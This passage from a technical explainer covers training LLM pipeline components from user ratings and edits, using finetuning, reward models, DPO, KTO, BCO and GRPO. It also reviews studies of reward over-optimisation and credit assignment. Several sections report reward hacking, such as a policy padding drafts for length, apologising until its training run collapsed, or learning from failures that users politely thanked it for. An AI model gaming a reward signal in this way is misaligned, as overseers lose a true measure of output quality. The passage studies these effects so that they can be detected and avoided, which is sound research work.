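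If the owner adds a fee that appears nowhere in the draft, an editor trained on the draft and the corrected version would learn to insert facts that its input doesn't contain. Someone therefore has to compare each correction with the trace before assigning it to a component.

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, combined approvals and corrections to finetune the router in NVIDIA's internal assistant. The router sends each employee's question to one of seven specialised parts of the system. The team collected 729 runs with a thumbs up and 32 corrected routing decisions. The corrections came from 140 decisions that a language model had flagged as wrong, most of them incorrectly. After removing duplicates, the team had 685 examples and trained on 60% of them.

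The finetuned 8-billion-parameter router chose correctly on 96% of the remaining examples. It matched the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Without finetuning, the small model scored 14%, or 86% with a better prompt.

The test could hardly have shown an improvement over the old router, because about 96% of the labels were the old router's approved decisions. It does show that a small model can learn to imitate a large one on a narrow task from a few hundred approved runs. The effect on users may have been slight, since routing errors accounted for only 26 of the 495 thumbs down.

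*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected separate feedback on search and reply writing, so the team didn't have to guess which component to credit for a result. At Airbnb, 40 customer support employees compared two suggested replies, reported whether they used one, marked which retrieved documents were relevant and named any that were missing. The missing documents served as corrections for the search component. After the team trained the system on labels from more than 5,000 cases, the share of relevant documents among the top 75 results rose from 63% to 71%, and an automatic helpfulness score for the replies rose from 0.66 to 0.71. The gain in helpfulness can't be attributed to finetuning alone, because the team trained the reply writer with a method that combines finetuning and preference learning.

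Training on replies that employees clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that employees had also used raised both, to 0.72 and 0.137. Citation accuracy may have improved because employees have a reason to check a reply before sending it to a customer.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

Users of writing and coding assistants edit outputs as part of their work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train on these edits. Let x be the request, y the model's response and y′ the user's edited version.

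As a demonstration, the edit is a target for ordinary finetuning, which raises log π(y′ | x).

As a preference, it is evidence that y′ is better than y. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

log σ( β log[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ),

where π₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the edited version relative to the response it replaced.

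A team can measure how much work an edit took the user, for example by counting the words changed. It can then train a model to predict this amount and use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to reduce it.

The theory shows when each use is likely to work. Let γ be the lowest probability, over all possible responses, that the user edits a response all the way to the ideal one. Misra and colleagues prove that one edit reduces the distance between the model's responses and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times its original size. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the distance remains. A model finetuned on the edits learns to imitate these partly corrected responses, so its error bound contains a term that more data can't remove.

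The bound for preferences has no such term, because a half-corrected response is still better than the original. The bound requires the logged responses to cover the kinds of output the trained model might write. Learning from cost requires similar coverage and a cost that is easy to predict.

The result for preferences also assumes that users tend to edit towards better responses, in exact proportion to how much more likely the ideal model is to write them. A user who deletes a correct paragraph to save space would violate this assumption.

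Misra and colleagues tested the demonstration and preference methods on summaries and emails. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited the responses of Llama 3.1 8B to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". A strong user applied the whole list, while a weak user applied only some of it each time. After training, a strong user edited 200 new responses. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to response length, so lower is better.

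| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

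As the theory predicts, training on demonstrations helped much more when the user made complete edits, and it barely helped with the weak user's summaries. Training on preferences was less sensitive to incomplete edits, but for the strong user it produced worse summaries than the original model did. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

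Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. The method in the last row trains all three models and uses an algorithm to favour whichever one users edit least. It never came first, but its largest shortfall against the best method was slightly smaller than any other method's. A team that doesn't know how thoroughly its users edit has good reason to combine the methods.

The cost method is untested because the researchers found it hard to implement. They also treat an unedited response as perfect. That is reasonable for an email that the user then sends, but in the question-answering service, most users who find a fault will leave without editing anything.

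### Finetuning every night on users' reactions

Most users don't edit outputs, so a team may want to learn from what users write next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this in 127 simulated deployments lasting from 14 days to a year. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, handled 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night the models trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, which Kongsilp calls lessons.

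In the main test, the model shopped in a simulated online store called WebShop. It began with a score of about 13 out of 100, and Kongsilp compared several judges over 14 days:

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |
| The model, without the user's reaction | 27 |
| The model, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
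| The true outcome | 63 |

Models that judged their own outputs improved for about a week and then declined. In a year-long test, five models that also read the user's reaction peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read the request and the user's reaction without seeing the result. One version counted polite reactions as success even when the user had given up. When a shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models using this judge learned from one to three such failures and collapsed after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It kept four of five models at 53 to 60 for two weeks, but it accepted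 only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

Across 97 two-week deployments, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (Spearman correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures to learn from.

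The first night is a fairer test because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 models that used the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 fell that low. These models had at most six lessons that night, so one bad lesson could dominate the training. A single mistake would matter less with thousands of examples.

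The task was also unusually simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to press the "buy" button, which a collapsed model no longer pressed.

In τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, the customer can't see the database that records whether the agent did the job. The judge correctly identified customers' thanks, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. On airline tasks before training, it found approval after 30% of failures and only 6% of successes. Some of those successes required the agent to refuse a request, and customers seldom thank an agent for that. After training, the larger model completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%.

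These failure rates were high partly because the small models failed most tasks to begin with, as in the calculation above, where half of the approved answers were bad. Kongsilp concludes that a verdict is worth learning from only if the user could check the result. The cat's owner could check the missing size against the railway's website, but most users won't do that.

Simulated users can show what happens to a model trained on failures that users thanked it for, but not how often real people thank a service that has failed them. Kongsilp set the simulated shopper's habits: when the model bought nothing, the shopper gave up 50% of the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and stayed silent otherwise. Real users may be blunter, or may return a week later to complain that a flight was never cancelled. The edits in Misra and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness, because they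 came from a simulated user that followed a written list of preferences and didn't get bored, as a real user might.

### Requirements and limits

Lambert reports that finetuning can work with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples in a given subject. At 140 thumbs up a day, the example service would take one to ten weeks to collect that many for each component. The examples would cover only requests that the pipeline already handles well, from users who choose to rate, so the team would have to commission rewrites for the rest.

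Training on correct examples can still narrow a model's skills. On τ²-bench, Kongsilp also trained models on true outcomes, so every training example was a success. About three quarters of the examples came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, for which it had no training examples. The retail change is within the noise, but telecom scores fell in all six deployments of this kind.

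Other experiments also find that finetuning erodes earlier skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised finetuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that KL divergence from the original model on the new task, which a KL penalty limits, strongly predicts forgetting. Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence smaller because it uses on-policy data, sampled from the model itself. This suggests that finetuning on recent approved outputs causes less forgetting than finetuning on human rewrites in an unfamiliar style.

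Mixing in old examples also helps. When Zhao and colleagues trained on old and new labels together, the top search results were 8% more accurate on old cases and 4% more accurate on recent ones than with new labels alone. The example service should keep some held-out requests of every kind, including those that rarely receive a thumbs up, so that its developers can see when the model gets worse at one of them.

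The loss is also the reason finetuning can't use the 60 daily thumbs down directly. For an approved output, the loss can't go below zero, which it reaches when the model is certain to write that output. If the team reversed the sign to make a rejected output less likely, the loss could fall without limit as the output's probability approached zero, and training could wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the negative examples as a simple way to prevent this. The remaining method is ordinary finetuning weighted by reward.

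A failed run can still become a training example if it is corrected. *AOI* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems, trains a model to turn failed attempts into corrected plans. Many of the failed attempts identify the faulty part but apply the wrong remedy, so much of the original work is worth keeping. Learning directly from thumbs-down ratings requires reinforcement learning or a preference method.

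## Reinforcement learning from human feedback for one component

RLHF can use the 60 daily thumbs-down ratings that supervised finetuning leaves out. If the team trains only the drafter and freezes the query writer, the search engine and the editor, nothing before the drafter changes. The drafter's inputs, which are questions with their retrieved passages, can therefore come from stored traces.

Users give a thumbs up or down to the edited answer, not the draft. Since the editor is frozen, the team can pass each new draft through it and reward the drafter for the edited result. This takes one more model call per draft. It also limits what the drafter can learn, because the editor may remove differences between drafts. If the editor deletes the carrier size from every draft, drafts with and without the size get the same reward. The team can avoid this by paying annotators to judge the drafts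 directly.

### Reward models from choices and from thumbs

A reward model takes an input x and a draft y and returns a number r(x, y). To train it on choices between two drafts, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each draft a strength of exp(r) and makes a draft's chance of winning equal to its share of the combined strength:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

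where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Drafts with scores of 2 and 1 should win 73% and 27% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the draft that the annotator chose. If the annotator chose the draft with a score of 2, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, it is 1.31, and training moves the scores towards each other.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every draft for the cat question would leave the predictions unchanged, so a high score means only that a draft is better than the other drafts for the same question.

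Each thumb rating applies to a single answer, so the reward model becomes a binary classifier that predicts P(thumb up | x, y) = σ(r(x, y)), where r is the log-odds of approval. The loss is −log σ(r) for a thumb up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a thumb down. A classifier that ignored its input would give every answer in the example a score of 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% chance of approval.

This form shows when biased rating rates do harm. As before, let q be true satisfaction, p the observed share of thumbs up, and k the dissatisfied users' rating rate divided by the satisfied users' rate. The earlier formula for p rearranges to

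log[p / (1 − p)] = log[q / (1 − q)] − log k.

The bias therefore subtracts log k from every score. If k is the same for all drafts that answer one question, the subtraction doesn't affect their ranking. But if dissatisfied users are less likely to click after a long answer, k is lower for long drafts, and the reward model overrates them.

Thumbs up and thumbs down also tend to come from different questions. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is good at writing and bad at coding, so most of its thumbs up come from writing requests. In the railway service, a classifier could predict many ratings correctly by recognising timetable questions and pet questions without reading the answers. It would then give ten drafts about the cat the same low score, and the drafter would learn nothing from them.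 Having people choose between two drafts for the same question avoids this problem.

### The objective and its solution

Let π be the drafter in training and π₀ the reference model, a frozen copy of the drafter from before training. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over drafts that π writes. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the same drafts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to write only the highest-scoring draft for each question.

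The solution has a closed form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible drafts y, which makes the probabilities under π\* add up to 1. Substituting r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x) into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

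Suppose there are only two possible drafts, with scores of 1 and 0. The table shows how often the trained drafter writes the better one.

| β | Both drafts equally likely before training | Better draft has a 0.1% chance before training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 96% |

With a β of 1, training shifts the probabilities of two equally likely drafts to 73% and 27%. With a β of 0.1, the drafter writes the higher-scoring one almost every time. A low β also lets training promote drafts that the original drafter hardly ever wrote, which helps if the reward model is right about them. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a value that worked with one reward model may be wrong for another.

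A team cannot compute Z(x) for every possible draft. It has to approach the solution by sampling drafts and adjusting the weights.

### One update with GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares several outputs for the same input. One update for the cat question could go as follows.

1. The drafter writes four drafts, and the system records their token probabilities.
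2. The reward model gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.
3. The learner subtracts the mean, 0.6, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.187. The results, called advantages, are about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1.
4. The learner changes the weights to make the tokens of the first draft more likely and those of the last two less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The second draft has no effect.
5. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update.

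The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the score an output should receive. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it doesn't need that model.

Every token in a draft gets the same advantage. If the best draft contains one false sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too, as finetuning on the draft would. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so differences of a hundredth can move the weights about as much as the large differences above. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no information.

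### DPO, KTO and BCO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Misra and colleagues applied to user edits, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The closed-form solution links each reward to a pair of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

DPO replaces π\* in this expression with the drafter being trained and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z(x) terms cancel because both drafts answer the same question. This gives the formula that Misra and colleagues used for edits, with the chosen draft in place of the edited version and the other draft in place of the original response. Training adjusts the drafter until the probabilities it implies fit the recorded choices. This requires no new drafts, but it requires two drafts for the same question, and the example service normally shows only one answer.

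KTO works with single thumbs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let u be log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which is positive if training has made the draft more likely. KTO maximises

λ₊ σ(β(u − z)) for a thumb up and λ₋ σ(β(z − u)) for a thumb down.

The reference point z is a rough estimate of the KL divergence. KTO computes it by pairing questions with answers to other questions in the same batch. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ₊ times the number of thumbs up is 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ₋ times the number of thumbs down. With 140 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, each thumb down should count 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as a thumb up.

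Because σ stays between 0 and 1, making a rejected draft less likely can improve KTO's objective only by a limited amount. This removes the problem that prevents ordinary finetuning from using thumbs down. σ is also flat at both ends, so examples far from the reference point hardly affect the weights. That protects the drafter from some misclicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO may also ignore hard but necessary examples.

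"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compared KTO with DPO by finetuning Mistral 7B on a public set of rated conversations. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the reference answers 60% of the time. It preferred the answers of a KTO model 63% of the time, although that model was trained on only one output per input and 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the result supports a claim that KTO is about as good as DPO, but not that it is better.

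Jung and colleagues' binary classifier optimisation (BCO) trains the drafter itself to classify drafts as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier's score is βu − δ, where δ is halfway between the average of βu for approved drafts and the average for rejected ones. They prove that the classifier's loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the same data, so reducing the classifier's loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

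The proof assumes that approved and rejected drafts come from the same questions. To correct for differences, BCO trains a small model to predict whether a question came from the approved or the rejected set, and gives more weight to rejected drafts whose questions resemble the approved ones. In a test with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a 1.6-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.2% of the time with a plain classifier loss and 16.2% with BCO. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that δ drifts towards whichever rating is more common in a batch, so they keep a separate running average for each.

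| Method | Ratings it needs | Models in memory | New drafts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Choices or thumbs, enough to train a reward model | Drafter, reference, reward model, score predictor | Yes |
| GRPO | The same | Drafter, reward model, and a reference if there is a KL penalty | Yes |
| DPO | Choices between two drafts for the same input | Drafter and reference | No |
| KTO | Single drafts with a thumb up or down | Drafter and reference | No |
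| BCO | The same as KTO | Drafter, reference and a small question classifier | No |

### Why a reward model fails during training

The reward model learned from people's ratings of drafts written by an earlier version of the drafter. As training changes the drafter, the reward model has to score drafts unlike any that people rated.

Some loss of accuracy would occur even without this change. Suppose each score is the draft's true quality plus an independent random error. Choosing the drafts with the highest scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. True quality still rises in this simple case, but more slowly than the score.

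Quality can fall when the errors are systematic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality. This may work well among the original drafts, most of which are of ordinary length, but training can keep making drafts longer until the extra length is padding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Training against it led the model to apologise persistently until the training run collapsed.

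Over-optimisation occurs when true quality declines while the reward model's score keeps rising. It is a form of reward hacking and can't be detected from the score that training maximises.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect with simulated ratings, because the necessary human ratings would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large reward model's scores for the language model's outputs.

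With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The gain rises, peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. According to the formula, it is back to zero when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For choosing the best of n samples, the curve was R(d) = d(a − bd). The researchers fitted that curve with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

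Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the true score at any given KL divergence. They compare its effect to early stopping and caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

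Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete. A team that chooses DPO to save computing power therefore still has to watch for over-optimisation.

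One remedy is to collect ratings of the new outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a simulated judge, which rated answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the true score dropped sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive.

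The best results came from training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original finetuned version. Models that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. To train this way, the example service would need to keep the original drafter and every batch of ratings.

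Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated judge with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. On this curve, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds about 11% less to the peak gain than going from 2,000 to 20,000, although it takes ten times as many new ratings.

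Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a team allows should grow only with log M, so a drafter trained on a small set of ratings should stay close to the original. The evidence is weaker for the exact curve than for the diminishing returns. For the smallest reward model, a plain log M fitted almost as well as that curve (explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%), and slightly better when the simulated judge made random errors. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing outputs instead of running reinforcement learning.

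### Fresh expert feedback on stories and research plans

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much expert feedback this kind of repeated updating requires. They chose two tasks whose outputs can't be checked automatically. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments.

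Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, critiqued each output and scored it out of 100 in place of human experts. For most of training, the reward came from a cheaper grader based on the same model as the writer.

Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores to find the best achievable result. This used on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered. Given only the expert's grading prompt, the cheap grader recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimisation set in.

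One group of methods changed the grader's prompt but not its weights. The expert model wrote a marking guide based on ten graded examples, and the writer trained against the guided grader. After every 50 steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the average had fallen significantly, training stopped and the expert gave feedback for a new guide. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples, but nearly all the improvement came before the first revision. For plans, it also recovered about 35%, which was no better than training against the grader with its original prompt.

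The more successful methods finetuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These runs collected new feedback at fixed intervals rather than waiting for over-optimisation.

| Writer | Expert samples at the start | Expert samples per later round | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
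| Qwen3-8B, stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

The smallest story run used up to 20 times fewer expert samples in total than direct training, and the largest used about three times fewer. For plans, full recovery took ten times fewer expert samples.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained to predict only the scores, with as much data as the largest story run, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. A grader trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both, given the same small number of samples. This is better evidence that written comments are useful than the mixed results of finetuning on users' complaints, although the critiques came from strong models that assessed every output in detail rather than from annoyed users.

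Giving the grader fresh outputs also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the story writer from its original weights, the graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the first-round grader, which had been given only the original model's stories, did not.

Results with human experts would probably be less certain. The expert model that trained the grader also judged the final outputs, so the writer may have learned to produce what that particular model rates highly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied noticeably. Even the smallest design would be a large project for human experts. At 20 minutes per story, the first 3,000 critiques would take 1,000 hours.

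Rewriting the writer's own prompt in response to expert feedback is much cheaper. It recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

### Requirements compared with finetuning

Finetuning can start with 1,000 approved drafts. Gao and colleagues' threshold suggests that a reward model needs at least 2,000 comparisons, and many more if it must stay reliable during long training. The example service collects 2,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in ten days, but each is less informative than a comparison because it also reflects how hard the question was.

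Reinforcement learning also takes more computing than finetuning, which processes a fixed set of examples a few times. In the story experiment, each step of reinforcement learning used eight prompts with eight stories each, so 500 steps meant writing and grading 32,000 stories. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, RLHF requires far more computing, data and time than simple finetuning. DPO, KTO and BCO avoid most of the generation, so they are more realistic options for a small team with stored ratings.

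The team can generate new drafts without live traffic, but new ratings are harder to get. Users rate only what the service shows them, so the team must either release each new drafter to some users or pay annotators to judge its drafts.

Like finetuning, RLHF needs a held-out test, but it also needs checks throughout training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring the KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices, its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies) and outputs with extreme scores. Reading the ten highest-scoring drafts would probably have exposed the apologies early. Accuracy on old choices is not enough, because the errors that matter occur in new drafts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for held-out human judgements of the final system.

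Small checks can miss a decline. If annotators approve 70 of 100 drafts, the margin of error is about nine points, so a fall to 65% at the next check could easily be chance. Ye and Benton tried to predict changes in the expert's score from the agreement between the expert and the cheap grader. Their method usually predicted an increase even while the expert's score was falling, so such estimates can't replace new human ratings.

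## Laboratory experiments on training several components from one final score

Training the drafter alone can't repair faults elsewhere in the pipeline. If the query writer's searches miss the railway's pet policy, the drafter can't report it. A team could instead train the query writer, drafter and editor together, using each run's single final score. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, nearly always with automatic scores instead of human ratings.

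### How one score can train every component

For one run, let x be the question, a₁ the search terms, s the passages, a₂ the draft and a₃ the edited answer. The probability of the trace is the product of the components' probabilities:

P(a₁, s, a₂, a₃ | x) = π₁(a₁ | x) · S(s | a₁) · π₂(a₂ | x, s) · π₃(a₃ | a₂).

Here π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the query writer, the drafter and the editor, and S is the search engine. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the term log π₂ depends on the drafter's weights. If R is the final score, the change in those weights that raises the average score fastest is therefore

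∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π₂(a₂ | x, s)],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the drafter's weights. S has disappeared, so the team has to run the search engine but never has to differentiate through it. The same formula with π₁ trains the query writer, even though its search terms affect the score only through the passages they retrieve.

The difficulty is noise. Suppose the score is a sum of independent parts,

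R = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + e,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the contributions of the three models and e is the rater's error. For the drafter, everything except c₂ is noise. It cancels out over many runs, so training still moves the drafter in the right direction on average. But if the four parts vary equally, three quarters of the variation in the score has nothing to do with the draft. With ten trained components the share is ten elevenths, and the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of components.

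In the cat example, the editor's cut gets a thumbs down, and the update then makes the query writer's search terms less likely, even though they were good. Such cases are common. In the earlier calculation, the drafter's work was acceptable in 63% of rejected runs.

### Rerunning the pipeline from one step

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, define a component's credit as the difference between two averages:

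A = E[R | input, output] − E[R | input].

The credit for a component's output is how much better the final score tends to be with that output than with the outputs the component usually produces for the same input. The method C3 measures this difference directly. For the drafter, it would restore the trace up to the retrieved passages, sample several drafts, and let the editor finish each one several times. A draft's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other drafts.

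The measurement is sound only if the trace contains everything the later components read. Random steps are acceptable if the system samples them again each time. If a component reads memory stored outside the trace, or a search index that has changed since the original run, the measurement is no longer guaranteed to be sound.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on mathematics problems with two small models, one writing a plan and the other a solution. With four reruns per alternative, C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh reruns. Two such reference rankings correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A critic, a model trained on the same reruns to predict the scores, had a correlation of 0.29.

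The final score was generally a less reliable guide to the first component's outputs in longer pipelines. The researchers split the reruns into halves and checked how closely the two halves agreed in ranking those outputs. The correlation was 0.64 with two components, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Length wasn't the only factor, since one three-component chain had a correlation of 0.16 and a four-turn workflow 0.46. The noise only doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the real differences between the alternative outputs almost vanished. When a component's output barely affects the final result, the component can learn very little from that result, even if it is measured carefully.

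C3 also improved training. On MATH500, which contains competition problems, the pair solved 82.8% after training with C3, 74.5% after training in which both models received the same score for the whole run, and 69.3% after training with a critic. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%. In these tests, the models could write at most 512 tokens at a time. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and different benchmarks, training with C3 raised the pair's average score by only 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic.

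An automatic check of the final answer supplied every score, so reruns needed no human ratings. Testing four alternatives for each of three components, with four reruns per alternative, would require 48 human ratings per question. The example service's 200 daily ratings would cover only four questions a day, so in practice a reward model would have to score the answers.

A substitute that takes less computation is to delete a component's output and measure how far the score falls. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind to discourage free-riding, in which one model contributes little but shares the reward. Chen and colleagues object that deletion measures the value of having the component, not the value of what it wrote. Deletion ranks one component's outputs correctly, but it distorts comparisons between components, and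 extra reruns don't remove the distortion.

### Multi-module GRPO

GRPO, described above for a single model, compares several outputs for the same input. In a pipeline, only the first component is sure to receive the same input in every run. The drafter's passages differ because the query writer's search terms did. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, relax the requirement as follows:

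1. Run the whole pipeline 12 times on the same question.
2. Score each final output.
3. Put all the query writer's first calls in one group, all its second calls in another, and so on for every component.
4. Give each call the final score of its run.
5. Compare the calls within each group and update the weights as in ordinary GRPO.

Some runs end early or call a component fewer times, which leaves a group with too few members. The procedure can fill the group by repeating one of its members.

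Separate groups may help keep training stable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a finding that a single baseline for all the models in a system can destabilise training because their rewards follow different distributions. But even with separate groups, a mediocre draft written from the right passages may still outscore a careful draft written from the wrong ones.

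Ziems and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on three tasks. In Banking77, a model assigns a bank customer's message to one of 77 categories. In PAPILLON, one component removes private details from a request before sending it to a stronger outside model, and another writes the final reply. The HoVer pipeline searches Wikipedia four times for the articles needed to verify a claim, with one component writing queries and another taking notes. The table averages the two models' scores.

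| | Banking77 | PAPILLON | HoVer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 61.5 | 77.3 | 60.1 | 66.3 |
| Prompt optimisation | 62.7 | 81.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Multi-module GRPO | 64.3 | 83.6 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
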